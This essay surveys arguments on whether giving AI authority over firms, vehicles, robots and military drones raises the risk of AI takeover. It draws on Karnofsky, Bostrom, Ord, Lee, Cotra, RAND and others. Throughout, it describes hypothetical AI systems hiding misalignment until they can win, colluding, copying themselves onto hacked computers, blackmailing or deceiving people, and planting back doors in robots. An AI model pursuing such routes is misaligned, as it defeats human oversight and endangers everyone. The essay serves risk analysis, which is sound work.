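# Does Putting AI in Charge of Company Decisions, Vehicles, Robots and Military Drones Raise the Risk of AI Gaining Control?

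## The question and the terms it needs

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize so much power that humans can no longer overrule them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who were among the founders of computing, all voiced some form of this worry. Companies and armed forces now give AI systems jobs with authority over money, machines and weapons, and a newer part of the debate is whether this makes a takeover more likely.

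Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, took up the question in a June 2022 essay. He assumed that AI systems would turn on humanity, that they would coordinate, and that they had roughly human abilities, and then asked how they could win. In the scenario he thought most likely, businesses spread AI through the economy because it is profitable. AI systems take part in high-level company decisions, and perhaps also operate large numbers of cars, robots, military drones and aircraft. They mostly behave well while their numbers grow, and wait until acting together would succeed. *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, an entry on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, cites the essay and presents a story of this type as one of many ways a takeover might go.

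The spread of AI into these roles seemed to Karnofsky to be "a default" but not "strictly necessary" for the danger, because he thought AI systems could also build up power using hacked servers and recruited human helpers.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only likelier

A handed-over position is a role that people deliberately give an AI and that lets it affect money, machines, weapons or institutions. People tend to confuse three different claims about such positions with one another.

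One claim is that AI could gain control only if people put it in charge of things like company decisions, vehicles, robots and weapons. If that were true, keeping AI out of those positions would be enough to prevent a takeover. The claim is false if AI could take over in even one other way, and Karnofsky believed it could.

Another is that the positions are enough by themselves. Stated without qualification, this is hard to defend, because an AI that runs a power station exactly as its operators wish has a great deal of power but has not taken over anything. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook* from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which a capable AI has, or could get for itself, all the access it would need to cause a disaster. The disaster still needs a catalyst, such as a wrong goal or an ordinary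 malfunction. Their definition includes access that an AI could acquire on its own, so they too think an AI could reach this position without anyone handing it the access. They come closer to saying that access is enough when they consider the long run. They speculate that once society is in this state, most paths eventually lead to loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a catalyst will never arrive. They reach that conclusion by mapping possible futures, without estimating how likely each one is.

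The remaining claim is that putting AI in charge of these things raises the probability of a takeover. It could do so without being necessary or sufficient for one, just as smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it. Judging the claim requires comparing two worlds whose AI systems have the same abilities and goals, and which differ only in what people have put those systems in charge of. Both the size and the direction of the effect are open to argument. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think that governments worn down by long wars may use AI to replace missing officials and officers, which would give a misaligned system more information, power and autonomy. They also accept that the effect could be much smaller, or even reversed, if AI assists human decision-makers and people keep the ability to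 intervene.

### What counts as gaining control

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and humans lose theirs as a result. This excludes a small group using obedient AI to subdue everyone else. Bales also notes that an AI could gain power without anyone losing it. Much of this literature defines power as whatever helps with almost any goal, such as money, and someone who gets rich by curing cancer doesn't disempower the patients. The claim that powerful AI would disempower humans therefore needs a separate argument. Bales distinguishes three losses that might follow: domination, in which AI systems control people illegitimately; incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its say over the direction of civilisation.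 A takeover, as Bales defines it, always involves disenfranchisement and may or may not involve the other two.

In a gradual loss of control, people delegate so much that they lose the practical ability to steer events, without any AI seizing control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, and define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a country loses some control when automated systems cause its food supply to fail, even though no AI gains any.

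The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, similarly distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control and concentrates on the active kind. Its definition covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This is wider than takeover, since an AI might operate uncontrolled on the world's computers without ruling anybody.

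The loss-of-control scenarios that researchers have described cover much more than AI seizing power. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of the 12 describe great harm that people could eventually contain, and four describe human extinction. At the bottom of their scale are "deviations", such as when OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Such incidents are useful to know about, but they are far from a seizure of power.

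A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It need not be hostile. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always sat in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment is different from incompetence. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that greater capability usually helps a clumsy targeting system, but may make matters worse if the system has learned to aim at the wrong things.

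### What a position consists of

Stix and colleagues divide a position into three components. The deployment context is the AI's intended use and setting. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army and an AI in a targeting system are both used in the military, but only the targeting job is high-stakes. A targeting system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action is an autonomous weapon. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for action in an AI's surroundings, such as an internet connection, an email account or a robot arm. Permissions are the actions the AI is authorised to take. An AI may be able to open and read a social media site without having permission to post, and an AI with permission to post still needs access to the site to do so.

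Suppose a small firm has an AI assistant in its accounts office, with an email account so it can read invoices, chase late payers and write to the bookkeeper. If the assistant had bad goals, it could do some damage, for instance by sending the bookkeeper a false invoice, but the bookkeeper would have to believe the message and make the payment. Now suppose the firm connects the assistant to its bank, which is a new affordance, and authorises it to release payments without a human signature, which is a new permission. The assistant could then pay the false invoice itself, without having to deceive the bookkeeper.

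Leverage is the power over society that an AI has through the positions it holds. The assistant's leverage has grown, but in one small firm it is still slight. If ten thousand firms use the same model for the same job, they also risk a common failure, in which one fault or unintended goal appears in all of them at once.

Bengio and colleagues give nearly the same list with slightly different labels: criticality (the importance of the systems the AI touches, such as energy grids and banks), access, and permissions. They note that an AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. They also expect competition to push companies towards looser limits where limits are slow or costly to build. The two publications are not independent sources, however, because Charlotte Stix also belonged to the Safety Report's writing group.

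Stix and colleagues focus on context, affordances and permissions because experts disagree about which abilities would make an AI dangerous, and at what level, whereas a government or a company can restrict an AI's access today. That is a sensible reason to start with positions, but it does not show that positions are the largest part of the risk. They argue that a malfunction in a high-stakes job would probably do more harm, and might spread before anyone could respond, but they do not claim that a malfunction is more likely there.

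### Splitting the probability

A simple formula keeps these matters apart:

**P(takeover) = P(misaligned) × P(attempt, if misaligned) × P(success, if attempted)**

P(misaligned) is the chance that, over some period, at least one relevant AI system has goals nobody intended. The second factor is the chance that such a system, or a group of them, then tries to seize power, and the third is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The factors can be multiplied even if they aren't independent, because each later factor is conditional on the events before it. A stricter or looser definition of misalignment changes the individual factors but not their product. If the coin-collecting agent counts as misaligned, P(misaligned) is close to one, and the product depends mostly on whether systems with unintended goals would ever try to seize power.

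The formula covers only takeover by misaligned AI. It excludes gradual loss of control, which involves no takeover attempt. It also excludes cases where an AI undermines human control because somebody told it to, a possibility Bengio and colleagues take seriously, since that AI is doing what its user intended. Nor does it cover accidental military escalation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that escalation need not begin with an AI deciding to start a conflict, because in a crisis one side can mistake an error for a deliberate act. Putting AI in positions of control may well matter to all of these dangers, but the dangers need separate treatment.

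The positions an AI holds bear most directly on the chance that a bid for power would succeed. Bales gives three reasons why some people think such a bid could succeed: AI systems would be numerous, they would be capable, and humans would already have given them a great deal of power. The capability threshold is the least ability an AI would need for an attempt to have a given chance of success. This threshold might be lower for an AI that already holds useful positions than for one that starts from nothing.

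Putting an AI in charge can also change the chance that it tries to seize power. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk, treats the decision to "go rogue" as a comparison between the AI's best option that involves seizing power and its best option that does not. The comparison depends on how much the AI wants what it would gain, how likely it is to succeed, how much it dislikes what it must do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how content it is with carrying on as normal. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking the company's payment system. She has even odds of getting away with it, and would have to live on the run if she did. Suppose the company now gives her authority to sign payments. Her odds improve, and she no longer has to break into anything, but she may also like the promotion and have more to lose. A position of authority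 could likewise make an AI either more or less likely to try to seize power. The better odds and easier path seem the more reliable effects, since they do not depend on the AI being satisfied with its work.

P(misaligned) depends mostly on training, so its link to positions is weaker, though it still exists. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that combatants short of time and resources may field systems they would otherwise have held back as insufficiently aligned. The type of work may also matter. Carlsmith observes that a short coding task leaves little time to acquire power and use it, while an instruction to help a company grow over five years calls for an AI that cares about distant results. Caring about distant results is one of the conditions Carlsmith sets for an AI to have reason to seek power at all.

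### Why the evidence comes in pieces

Each kind of evidence covers some of these factors and misses others. Theoretical argument can connect all three and show that a route to takeover is possible, but it supplies no trustworthy numbers. Experiments on AI models bear on the first two factors, because they can show whether a model pursues unintended goals and whether it acts on them when a test gives it the opportunity. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and that behaviour in tests often fails to predict behaviour in use. Studies of people help with the last factor, because an attempt is less likely to succeed if supervisors notice it and intervene. Surveys of experts record opinion about the product of all three factors without measuring any of them. Observation of systems in use can establish how much leverage AI holds and what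 goes wrong from day to day, but it provides little evidence about takeover attempts. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems behave well until they expect to win, so a record of good behaviour could come from trustworthy systems or from systems waiting for a chance to succeed.

No experiment can test the claim as a whole. The outcome would affect an entire civilisation, and there is no second one to serve as a control group. A simulated company or battlefield leaves out the police, banks, armies and rival AI systems that would respond to a real attempt, and a trial realistic enough to include them would risk causing the event it was meant to study. Kempkey and colleagues faced a related difficulty. They were willing to use a formula much like the one above for terrorism, multiplying the rate of attempts by the rate of success and the severity of the harm. They declined to use one for loss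 of control over AI because they considered the mechanisms still too speculative and thought even rough values would give a false impression of precision.

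## Theory: could AI gain control without being given such positions?

Karnofsky argued on numerical grounds that giving AI such positions was not "strictly necessary" for it to gain control. He assumed that the AI systems were hostile and cooperating with each other, so his argument concerns only P(success, if attempted). He also assumed that they had roughly human abilities, meaning that each could do what a skilled person can do working remotely from a computer.

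### From copies to factories

Companies commonly train a leading AI model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, but running one copy takes only a few dozen, according to *Train once, deploy many* by the research group Epoch AI. So a company that has just finished training a model already has the hardware to run a great many copies of it.

Karnofsky estimated how many, using figures adapted from a forecasting report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He supposed that training the first model with human-level abilities would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second:

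**10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds**

A year is about 32 million seconds, so the computing used to make the model would be enough to run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is around 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. The copies could also work around the clock, so each would work about four times as many hours in a year as a human employee.

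Both inputs were 2022 assumptions about a system that Karnofsky imagined arriving around 2036, and changing either one changes the answer by the same factor. If a copy takes ten times as much computing to run, which was the central estimate in Cotra's report, the same training budget is enough to run only 30 million copies.

Copies with the skills of engineers, scientists and traders could then earn money. Karnofsky expected them to spend it on renting more hardware, and to research ways of running more copies on the hardware they had, so their population might grow into the billions. None of this requires a position of authority. An AI would need an account with a cloud provider, which it could open through a human helper or by posing as a person, since people can rent servers online.

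If people realised that AI systems were trying to take control, they could shut down or attack the few sites that hold most of the servers. So the AI systems would need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, property where they can run servers and factories safely. They might win over human allies through deception, blackmail or honest promises of good treatment later, and the allies would buy the land and rent the servers in their own names. They might instead falsify what their own company sees, so that its servers appear to be doing the company's work when they are doing something else. Or, if they already operated plenty of drones and other military equipment, they might defend a piece of territory. Only this last route depends on people having put AI in charge of weapons.

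The AI systems could use the headquarters to buy more property, build factories, design weapons and manufacture robots with hidden back doors. They could also break into the computers that control other people's equipment. Karnofsky thought the headquarters could become strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. He also thought the full extent of the threat might stay unclear until AI systems elsewhere joined in.

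The later steps of the argument are weaker. People earn money and rent servers from a desk every day, but nobody has assembled an army that way, and Karnofsky lists possibilities here without working any of them through. The argument also depends heavily on the copies cooperating. A population of 300 million would be much less alarming if it split into factions or if some copies reported the others. When readers pressed him on this, Karnofsky agreed that there was no clear answer, but he thought cooperation at least reasonably likely, because developers would probably build the systems by very similar methods and the systems might resemble one another more than they resembled people.

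### How many copies could run today

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gave an estimate that it called speculative. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, was producing about 19 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for an eight-hour day gets through about 240,000 tokens, so by this measure OpenAI had about 80 million digital workers. But a token from GPT-5 may accomplish less than a token of human thought. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a middle estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

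Karnofsky's figure is at the very top of that interval, but it counts copies that can do anything a remote worker can do, whereas Epoch AI's "digital workers" can do only the tasks that GPT-5 could manage. The two estimates are also based on different hardware. OpenAI's machines for serving users could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, so they would need about 270 years to perform the 10³⁰ operations that Karnofsky assumed for training. If each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, as he assumed, those machines could run about 1.2 million copies.

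OpenAI has since acquired more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a standard AI chip. The October estimate assumed 1.1 million. Scaling the 7 million up in proportion gives about 11 million.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. Together they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, with each user receiving at least 35. At 35 tokens per second each, between 14 million and 570 million copies could run at once. The low figure assumes long inputs, which are usual when an AI works on an extended task, so it is the better guide to a long and complicated plot.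 World capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, which would bring the range to roughly 50 million to 1.9 billion copies by the end of 2026.

So the world could already run about as many copies of a leading model as Karnofsky had in mind, ten years ahead of his date, though the copies would be spread across many owners and would not all be the all-round remote workers he imagined. Forecasters expect a single company to reach such numbers too. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. *Counting AGIs*, which collects earlier estimates, quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

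A large workforce does not necessarily have power. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff but threatens no government, because its staff obey the law, disagree with one another and stop work at the end of the day. Karnofsky's argument depends on an AI workforce that is large, has none of these limits and is not stopped in time.

### If people hold back

Karnofsky thought the world might in many ways be more dangerous if people were cautious and ran human-level AI on only a tiny part of its computers. He described this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone who got hold of a large amount of computing power could turn it into a large number of AI workers. An AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, recruit a handful of people, earn money and rent more servers, until its human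 allies were running a huge population of copies. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people with a trading firm. The AI would also face few rivals for the hardware.

This scenario bears most directly on whether AI needs to be given such positions to gain control, because in it people have given AI almost nothing. If one system with an internet connection could grow into millions, keeping AI from running companies or piloting aircraft would not help much.

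It fits the present less well than it fitted 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing power is probably outside the leading AI companies, but little of it seems to be idle. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, and expects a shortage. An escaped model would have to outbid paying customers for chips or take capacity from people who were using it and might notice. There would also be many other AI systems running, some of them looking for intruders. A slump in demand for AI could make chips easier to get by leaving data centres half empty.

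### Superintelligence and the power of words

Karnofsky assumed human-level AI systems because an older and better-known argument had relied on much more capable AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI with "superpowers", meaning abilities that substantially exceed what the rest of civilisation can do combined. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money.

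His takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and gains whatever superpowers it lacked. Next, it makes a long-term plan, behaves cooperatively and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly, and may begin by killing the people who could oppose it. In this scenario, nobody has to give the AI positions of control, because a system better at hacking, planning and persuasion than everyone else combined can get them for itself.

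That conclusion follows almost from the definition. People disagree about whether such a system is possible and whether intelligence leads to power so readily. In a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that most of the growth in brain size during the evolution leading to humans brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, but Davis wondered whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

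In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI could seize control without robots, and calls the idea that it would need them "a major misconception". An AI without a body can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but Ord thinks these are enough. He gives the examples of Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who were not especially strong but gained control over large parts of the world by using words to get millions of people to fight for them.

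Hitler and Stalin support Ord's argument a little less than he suggests. Both were persuasive, but each also rose through an office that others gave him. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, and the Communist Party made Stalin its general secretary. Their persuasion was much more effective when they had a police force to back it up. Their careers are equally consistent with the idea that a person can gain power through persuasion and the idea that giving someone a powerful position is a mistake.

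Ord also sketches how an AI could gain control. In his scenario, an AI gets onto the internet and hides thousands of backup copies on insecure computers, so that nobody can be sure of deleting it. It then takes over millions more machines, uses them to empty bank accounts, and recruits human helpers with the money, blackmail or propaganda. By then it is about as powerful as a rich criminal organisation and harder to get rid of. Human hackers have already done each of these things separately. Ord calls the last step, from that level of power to world power, more speculative. It might involve new weapons, manipulated leaders, or people under the AI's control using weapons of mass destruction.

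The early steps also pose a practical difficulty. Almost any large disk can store a backup copy, but a leading model needs dozens of linked specialist chips to run. Millions of hijacked home computers would be useful for storing copies and stealing money, but they would run the model poorly. The AI would still need data centres, which other people own and staff, and whose electricity someone has to pay for.

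Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They answer the same question on the book's website, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, by comparing an AI with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They argue that an AI could get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that had flattered its users, many of them demanded it back, though the model had not been trying to gather supporters. In another case, hundreds of people turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade because of text written by a language model. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

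These cases do show that AI can get people to act in the physical world. But going to a parade takes an evening and complaining about a discontinued product takes less, which makes both very different from helping to build a weapon and keeping it secret.

### The trouble with conspirators

The journalist Timothy B. Lee objected in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023) that an AI would need people willing to work on a project for months or years while hiding it from their friends and families. People trust old friends more than strangers, and conversations in person more than emails. An AI might con some gullible people out of money, but Lee found it hard to imagine how it would inspire that kind of loyalty in many of them.

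Lee also looked at how earlier superweapons were developed. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible. He could not build one himself, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and had Einstein sign it. The bomb took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of workers to build, and President Truman decided how to use it. If an AI had a brilliant idea for a weapon, the people who could build the weapon might likewise keep control of it.

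Lee answered Karnofsky by name in the discussion below the article on Understanding AI. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do next. Most rich countries require a permit for a large factory, he argued, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were making, and some of them would tell the government. A deserted island would have no port or airport, it would be even harder to get workers there, and the US government would probably notice the sudden deliveries. Small workshops scattered around the world could make rifles, but a global war requires heavy equipment.

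Readers replied that an AI could earn money in remote jobs and hire people without meeting them, or break into someone's email and blackmail them. One pointed out that warehouse workers already pick and pack goods by following instructions on a computer, so an AI that compromised the computer could have goods sent anywhere without anyone knowingly helping it. Lee liked the examples but could not see how they would lead to an AI taking over the world.

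His objection is stronger against a secret army than against a lawful business. A company that makes warehouse robots or military drones can get its permits, hire honest engineers and answer inspectors' questions truthfully without its staff ever learning that someone has hidden a back door in the software. Karnofsky's suggestion about robots with back doors is an example. Such a plan would still take years and could fail at the first thorough audit, but it would not require thousands of people to keep a secret.

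A writer in The Spectator raised another objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that an AI that has to bribe or seduce people depends on them, so they could still shut it down. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI could first copy itself so widely that switching off any one machine wouldn't stop it, or pay a laboratory by email to make a plague that only the AI could cure. The plague would give people a reason to keep the AI running, but only if the laboratory filled the order without asking what it was for.

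### RAND's extinction study

Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to quantify the physical side of the problem. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, summarised the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in May 2025. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try and whether it could cause lesser disasters.

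The team first considered nuclear weapons and concluded that people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. Humans are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The warheads also could not irradiate all of the world's usable farmland.

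The team considered disease more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought that a designer could probably kill nearly everyone by combining several pathogens, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. To cause extinction, somebody would then have to kill the people in communities that had cut themselves off.

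In the third scenario, an AI deliberately heats the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred megatons of them would leave nowhere habitable. With carbon dioxide, people could still survive by moving towards the poles. The mass of gas needed is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, but the AI would have to get the gases made without international monitors stopping it.

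Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in any of these cases. It must have human extinction as an objective. It must control the key physical systems, such as the means to launch missiles or the plants that make the chemicals. It must be able to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing for long enough. It must also be able to keep operating without people, because causing extinction would take further work after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

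The article's tone is reassuring, but RAND judged two of the three scenarios possible, though immensely difficult. The larger problem for this report is that RAND tested for extinction, which is much harder to achieve than control. If an AI ruled over 8 billion living people, it would have taken over, but RAND's test would not count it.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, argues mainly that an AI could take control without killing everyone. Conquerors seldom do. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 percent of the population. The pathogen in RAND's scenario could kill 99.99 percent of people without causing extinction. The Observatory adds that an AI in control could cause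 extinction later, at any time and by any method.

The comparison shows how few deaths a conquest may take, but not that it takes little physical force. Germany had invaded four days before the bombing and had already overrun much of the Netherlands, and the Dutch could see the army they surrendered to. An AI with only an internet connection would have to make an equally believable threat some other way.

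The reply also objects that RAND tested only three methods, when an AI cleverer than the team might think of a fourth. That is fair, but no list of scenarios could ever satisfy this objection. One of the reply's readers defended RAND for choosing a narrow question on purpose. The Observatory found something more useful in RAND's full report. RAND's researchers regarded two ways of causing a nuclear attack as serious risks: deceiving the people with authority to order one, and gaining unauthorised control of the weapons. They set these aside as threats to the species only because they thought people would survive a nuclear winter. Neither route involves a government deciding to put AI in charge of its missiles.

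### Who would look after the machines?

RAND's fourth requirement is that AI can carry on without people. Lee argued separately in 2023 that AI depends on people, because it runs in data centres that people keep working. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he wrote, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI on it. Robots could not take over the repairs, because few could mend a power line or replace a failing server, and the robots themselves would need people to mend them.

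People disagree about whether this will stay true. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra proposed watching for the point at which AI systems could survive and multiply indefinitely without humans, and thought it plausible within five to ten years. The AI systems would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories as well as the data centres. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra says this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. Lee's middle estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

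Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software, which is improving fast. Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, and better software could make them much more useful. Lee thinks the problem is their bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week will never pay for itself. He also doubts that the knowledge needed to run factories is written down anywhere. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently able AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

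Cotra also asked about a halfway stage, more relevant to the question of control, in which people do the remaining physical work wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee agreed that this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people altogether. He doubted that people would accept it, and thought it would take tens of millions of them, while Cotra's estimate was thousands.

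An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, but no particular reason to leave them in charge. Every human government has depended on workers it could not replace, and many were still tyrannies. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI would need robots that can work without humans if it wanted a world without them, but not if it were content to enslave them.

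An AI's dependence on human workers still gives people some control over it, because the workers who keep the power on can also turn it off. That control lasts only while enough of them know what is going on and are willing to act together, and a sensible AI would try to prevent both. How long it lasts also depends partly on how quickly companies give maintenance jobs to robots, so handing over ordinary physical work could raise the risk even if no single job looks dangerous.

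### Taken rather than given

Lee concluded that people should keep control of the physical world, an approach he called "physicalism". He would be cautious about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones, because an AI could eventually use them to take over. This comes close to saying that an AI could not take over without such machines, at least for some decades. He may be right that an AI would need physical control, but it might buy, build, hire or steal that control rather than be given it.

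Buying and hiring take money, and it is easy to think of plausible ways for an AI to make or steal it. But hiring workers and buying property both involve people who ask questions. Building is slower than buying or hiring. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* describes a scenario in which an AI first takes over one country through a human puppet, then has its robots build more robots there. The country's government, army and weapons would give the AI the physical means it needs, and the building might take about a year. Other countries could attack if they found out during that year. The scenario also starts by assuming that the AI can gain control of a state through manipulation, which is most of the difficulty.

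Of the ways AI could take control without being given it, hacking has the best track record, though a modest one. Lee asked Matthew Middelsteadt, a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center, for the most important cyberattacks on physical facilities in the preceding 15 years. Middelsteadt named a computer worm that slowed Iran's uranium enrichment in 2010, an attack that cut off electricity to about 200,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and one that shut down an American fuel pipeline for a few days in 2021. Lee thought that even if AI made such attacks a hundred times more common and ten times more damaging, they would be a nuisance rather than a threat to humanity's existence.

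In the Ukrainian case, utility workers got the power back within hours because they could bypass the computers. A company that has replaced such workers with an AI system has lost that way of recovering, so the damage a hacker can do depends on what people have automated. It also depends on the number of machines. RAND researchers warn in a separate paper on robotics that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. This could happen even if the robots' owners had never put that AI in charge of anything and had only bought robots that take instructions over a network.

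A policy that only forbids companies to give AI authority over cars, robots or drones offers less protection if an AI can break into them without permission. A car run by ordinary software is as vulnerable to takeover as one driven by a leading model. Lee suggests keeping the computers that run power plants and pipelines off the internet, giving passengers a manual override, and perhaps limiting the number of self-driving cars if nobody can make them secure. These measures would make machines harder to take over or misuse, so an AI that had been given no authority would need to be more capable to gain control.

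## Theory: why handing over such positions could make a takeover easier

An AI needs less skill to take over if its owners have already put it in charge of an army than if it has to buy, build or steal one. Khursheed and Turner argued in August 2026 that armed forces that integrate AI into their operations give it what it would otherwise have to seize, so a less capable system could succeed.

An AI that already flies a country's drones can skip most of the buying, hiring and hiding that an AI with only an internet connection would have to do. It still has to choose when to act, deal with the forces it does not control, and keep the drones fuelled and armed. It has fewer tasks left, though they may be very hard.

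Handing over such positions should make the most difference for AI systems of intermediate ability, which could use an army but could not raise one themselves. A weaker system in charge of a drone squadron would probably lose the drones, while a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes could get them without anyone's permission.

If AI keeps improving, integration could also make a takeover possible sooner, because an AI would need less capability to succeed. Researchers would then have less time to learn how to make AI trustworthy. That is a reason to care about what people hand over now, even if a later AI could take over without that help.

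This reasoning gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends partly on whether people can take the access back. Drones that an officer can ground within a minute are much less useful to a rebellious AI than drones that only the AI can control.

### Defence that nobody can switch off

Cotra thinks that people may become unable to take back the access they give AI. In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix security flaws as fast as other AI systems can discover them. Auditors may come to need AI to spot fraud that AI commits, and the police may need drones to stop murders by drone. She expects that every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI for protection from other countries' AI-run militaries.

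A government in that position might discover that its air defence system was misaligned and still not dare to turn it off, because its rivals' systems would still be running. The AI would then not need to hide or defend itself very well to stay in operation.

Cotra also worries about dependence on a single company. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, that lead could become a very large gap in ability. One company's AI might then be so far ahead that neither human institutions nor any other AI could defend against it, and people would have to rely on that AI to protect them from itself. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, the result would be a human seizure of power, but the same dependence would help a misaligned AI just as much.

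She suggests that governments could require AI companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would have to check that companies do both. She is less keen on trying to keep several companies at a similar level, because a closer race leaves each of them less time for safety work.

Total dependence is a forecast. Cotra's post explains how it could happen but doesn't give evidence that it is happening as fast as she fears. Her explanation is plausible for computer security, where attacks are fast and defenders can install new software in a day. It is less obviously plausible for armies, which take much longer to re-equip.

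### One fault in many machines

Human soldiers can resist bad orders, a safeguard that an army of machines may lack. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, describes a military as a network that passes orders downwards. An order to take an island becomes thousands of smaller ones, such as an order to steer a ship to certain coordinates. This works only if nearly everyone obeys. But soldiers can also question an order, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful, so they do not automatically carry out a corrupt order from the top.

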